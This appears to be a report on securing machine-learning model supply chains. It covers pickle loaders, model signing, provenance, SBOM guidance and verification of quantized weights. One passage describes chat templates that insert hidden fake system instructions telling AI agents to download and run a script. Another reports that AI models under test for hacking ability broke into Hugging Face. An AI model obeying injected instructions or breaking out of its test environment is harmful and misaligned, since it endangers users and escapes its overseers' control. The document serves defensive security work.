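PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. Its allowlist covers the functions that ordinary PyTorch models need. Kellas and colleagues compared this list with the functions in 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would reject.

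A user whose model fails to load can add functions to the allowlist, but has to decide which are safe. Switching off the protection is easier, and some libraries do this for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns off the restricted loader because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't allow. Someone with the latest version of PyTorch may therefore load a Flair model without the protection that PyTorch provides by default.

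Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce this problem by creating a separate allowlist for each library. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting with the definition of the type of model the user wants to load. It lists the functions Python would need to rebuild that model, then does the same for every type of object the model can contain, until it finds nothing new. This takes about 14 seconds for a typical library. When a file later refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still work if the blocked function was needed only for something unimportant, such as a record of its training.

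The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, alongside PyTorch's loader and the scanner ModelScan:

| Tool | Harmless models refused or flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 95 of 252 (37.7%) | 0 of 84 |
| PickleBall | 51 of 252 (20.2%) | 0 of 84 |
| ModelScan | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |

PyTorch's loader and PickleBall both stopped every attack but refused many harmless models. PyTorch's loader opened every harmless model from 12 of the 16 libraries tested and none from the other four, which included Flair and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall opened 17 of the 18 Flair models but refused 36 of the 51 models from the newer YOLO version, largely because those files used inconsistent names for the same functions. For most people, PyTorch's loader would probably refuse a smaller share of models than the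 37.7% in this test, because the researchers deliberately chose libraries that define their own types of model. Their survey figure of 15.4% is a better guide for popular pickle models.

PickleBall also needs more work before it is easy to use. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their tool could analyse it properly.

The perfect scores against malicious models are also little evidence of protection against attackers who set out to defeat an allowlist. All but two of the 84 models came from earlier scans of Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. An attacker targeting an allowlist might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out. Researchers have since reported a way past PyTorch's restricted loader, so using one does not justify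 opening files from untrusted sources.

### What a safe weight format leaves exposed

Safetensors and restricted loaders protect only the step in which a program reads the weights. They do not cover remote code, and one of the malicious models JFrog found in November 2026 contained nothing else. They also do not cover the chat template, which a GGUF file includes with the weights and a safetensors model usually has in a separate file.

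The programs that run GGUF models generally stop a template from running operating system commands, but a template can still add text that the user never sees and that the model may treat as an instruction. According to Düzgün, the company Pillar Security demonstrated this in July 2025, and the five malicious models he reported in November 2026 used it in real attacks.

In the main campaign, the attacker uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with the Windows program already hidden in them. Their templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker changed them to make the models begin every answer with the unpacking command. Anyone who downloaded the files before then received the program without that command. These two models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, so the number of people who saw the command may be much smaller than the number of downloads.

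The other three models came from a different account and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its effect is unknown.

Safetensors would have blocked part of the first attack, because since the 2023 audit its library has rejected files with anything after the last array. It would not have blocked the templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files while they were online. It advises organisations to replace a model's built-in template with one they have reviewed, and to keep command-running agents off machines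 with real accounts.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). This did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. On the same day, KIberblick found an exact copy of one of the files still available from Ollama, another service for sharing and running models. The copy's page showed 173 downloads.

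## Signing models and recording their origin

Scanners and safe file formats cannot show who published a model or whether someone has changed it since. A model hub displays the name of the account that uploaded each model, but names are easy to imitate.

In May 2026 HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. An account named Open-OSS had uploaded it under the same name. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The attacker had also added instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

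The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that matched one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository, but for most of a day the malware had the usual signs of a trustworthy model, a familiar name and a large audience.

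In model signing, the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a set of model files. The signature is meant to give users better evidence of who signed the files and whether they have changed since.

### How signing works

Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, describes the process. With the public log that some signers use, it has five steps:

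1. The signing program calculates a hash of each file, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long however large the file is. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one.
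4. It may also record the signature in a public log.
5. After downloading the model, the user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It then calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

A single signature over the manifest is easier to check than a separate one for each file, and it prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. The signature has its own file, so the publisher does not have to alter the model, and the method works with any model format.

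Users also need to know whose public key they have. Traditionally, a certificate authority checks the owner's identity and issues a certificate linking that identity to the key. The owner may use the same private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious files in the owner's name.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer, or the automated system that trained the model, proves its identity through an existing login. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log so that users can verify the model after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models that an employee has signed in its name without permission, which would make such a release hard to hide but would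 not prevent it.

### An example with three files

Suppose a publisher releases a model with three files but signs a manifest that lists only the first two. An attacker later changes the configuration file and the chat template on the hub. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash after download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 3fa1… | 3fa1… | Unchanged |
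| `config.json` | 9c07… | 51be… | Changed, so verification fails |
| `chat_template.jinja` | Not listed | d240… | Nothing to compare |

The attacker could put the new hash of `config.json` into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong person, so the user has to know which identity to expect. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS, and a program that accepted any valid signature would have approved it.

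If the attacker had changed only the chat template, both listed files would still match. A program that compared only those two would accept the model, while a stricter one would reject it for containing an unlisted file. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could apply the stricter check to uploads.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng observe that developers routinely verify model weights but leave templates and configuration files poorly protected. A publisher can avoid this gap by listing every file in the manifest.

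### Who signs models

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommended signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone later uploads the model, puts it into an application, or builds another model from it.

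The project published its signature format in June 2025 as the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, so that other software could create and check the same signatures. One signature can cover weights, configuration files and even datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Publishers can sign with Sigstore, their company's existing certificates, or a plain pair of keys.

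Nvidia adopted the method early. According to the Coalition's paper, it has signed every Nvidia model published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Nvidia controls both the catalogue and these models, which makes signing simpler than on a hub with thousands of unrelated publishers.

Google tried the harder case of signing user-uploaded models on Kaggle, its model hub. People uploaded models as usual, and Kaggle automatically signed each one using the uploader's account. Kaggle then checked the signature and displayed the result, and users could repeat the check. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated signing, but calls the work an experiment and a prototype. Pearcy (2025) also wrote in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that Google was "prototyping" it, so Kaggle is weak evidence of widespread adoption.

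Automatic signing spares publishers almost all the work, but it happens only at upload, so the signature shows which account uploaded the files but not whether somebody tampered with them after training. The Coalition therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication. Automatic signing also relies on the hub to confirm the uploader's identity, so an attacker who took control of the hub might be able to sign altered models in other people's names.

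In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face after exploiting a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI used as a download proxy (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. Incidents like this are a reason for users to check the publisher's signature on their own computers, because that check does not depend on the hub or the proxy being secure.

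The Coalition's claim that model signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a hub altering a model is too strong. A hub could still replace a signed model with an unsigned one, and users would notice only if they checked for the signature.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

A basic signature identifies the signer but gives no account of how the model was made. A provenance record adds this history in a form that others can verify. The Coalition for Secure AI divides signed statements about models into three types:

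- An integrity claim states that a model has a particular hash.
- A provenance claim states that the model came from a particular process and particular inputs, such as a training program, a dataset and an earlier model.
- A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a test.

A company that adapts another developer's model could sign a provenance claim containing the hashes of the original model, the training data it used and the adapted model. If someone later discovered malicious examples in that data, the company's customers could find out whether their model was affected. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Sigstore to let publishers prove facts about the datasets they used.

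A signature only proves who made a claim, so a publisher could still sign a false list of training data. The Coalition accepts this, and expects users to stop trusting publishers whose claims turn out to be false. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but an attacker can open another account.

The Coalition treats provenance as a later stage of adoption. Organisations first sign model files, then link the signatures of related models, and finally add detailed records that software can check against company rules. When OpenSSF published its specification, the signature format did not yet include information about training data and hardware, though OpenSSF planned to add it. A signature in this format therefore does not mean that the publisher has documented how it trained the model.

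A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. A version for AI also covers models and datasets. The list is useful without a signature, but a signature lets readers check who wrote it and whether anyone has edited it since.

### What governments ask for

On 12 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the G7 published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes it as its first guidance on the subject. The guidance supplements the ordinary software bill of materials, which AI systems still need. According to CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), CISA and its partners ask organisations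 to document models, datasets, software components, providers and licences.

The guidance is voluntary. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The firm thinks following the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties.

CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from other countries followed on 29 July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It updates a US list from 2021 and applies to all software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) explains that this includes AI software and that organisations should produce SBOMs and request them from suppliers.

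Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) deals more directly with downloaded models. The NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre are among the agencies that joined in its release, and the Directorate updated it in March 2026. It asks organisations to:

- require and keep bills of materials for AI systems;
- check models using hashes or digital signatures;
- keep a registry of model versions that they have verified, tested and approved;
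- use file formats that cannot run code where possible.

None of the measures in the document are mandatory, and the Directorate leaves each organisation to decide which to prioritise based on its own assessment of the risks.

Trent (2026) writes in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, turns software bills of materials from good practice into a legal requirement. He also warns that AI coding tools often add components that never appear in these lists, so a company could produce the required document and still not know everything its product contains.

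### Malicious models with valid signatures

A signature offers no protection if the signer is malicious or has unknowingly signed a harmful file. Pearcy gives the example of the attack on SolarWinds, a company that makes software for managing computer networks. Malicious code in its product went undetected for months, partly because the files had a valid signature confirming that they came from SolarWinds.

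Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, so it benefits if customers decide they need scanning as well as signing. The argument is still sound. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication.

Signing would have done little against the attacker who added malicious chat templates to GGUF models in November 2026, because the attacker owned the repositories and could have signed each new version. Signing does complement scanning, since a company can scan and test a model once, then use its hashes to confirm that later copies are identical. This would not correct a mistake in the original scan.

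### Low-precision copies of signed models

Many people who run language models on their own computers download quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes these versions. Quantizing a model changes its files and therefore their hashes, so the developer's signature does not cover the new version. Converting a pickle file to safetensors has the same effect.

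The person who quantized the model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature only identifies who made the file. A dishonest person could tamper with the weights and sign them just as easily. To prove that the file is a faithful copy of the original, somebody else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything Liu and Tsai's method required to repeat the conversion exactly. The original weights and any calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding of weights) were available for 148, but none fully described the software environment used for the conversion. The GGUF format has no field for this information.

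The environment can affect the hash because quantization involves choosing a scale for each small block of weights. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation or keep them separate, with rounding in between. This tiny difference can change the chosen scale, and therefore the stored bytes and the hash.

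The result of 0 out of 198 shows that publishers disclose too little, but many of the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that gave more detail than most. They could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, from the published information alone. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they exactly reproduced seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

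They also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of model quality. Using it by default would make independent checks much easier. They recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of all the inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the work.

An approximate comparison would be less safe. In tests, an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights without the changes being distinguishable from ordinary differences between systems, and a carefully targeted change escaped detection altogether. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion, so if the original weights were malicious, the copy would be too.

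### Checking signatures before a model runs

A signature is useful only if someone checks it, and companies that run models on servers rarely check signatures automatically. Kliukovkin (2026) studied KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers, in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. He concludes that publishers such as Nvidia sign models, but that enforcement during download "remains manual".

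Kubernetes can check the signature on a software package before starting it, but KServe usually downloads the model afterwards from a hub or online storage, so the check does not cover the model's files. If someone has replaced the model there, the server will load the replacement.

A tool from the Sigstore project can add a signature check, but only to programs that an administrator has marked, and it works separately from KServe's download process. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed building the check into the component that downloads models. An administrator would specify the expected hash or the permitted signer, and KServe would not start a model that did not match.

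He measured how much time this would add, since a large language model can take up 140 gigabytes. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the files again afterwards to calculate it added as much as 53%. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check if the software can do it during the download.

The proposal was still under review when Kliukovkin published his study in July 2026. It would check a model only once, before the server starts using it, so another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards.
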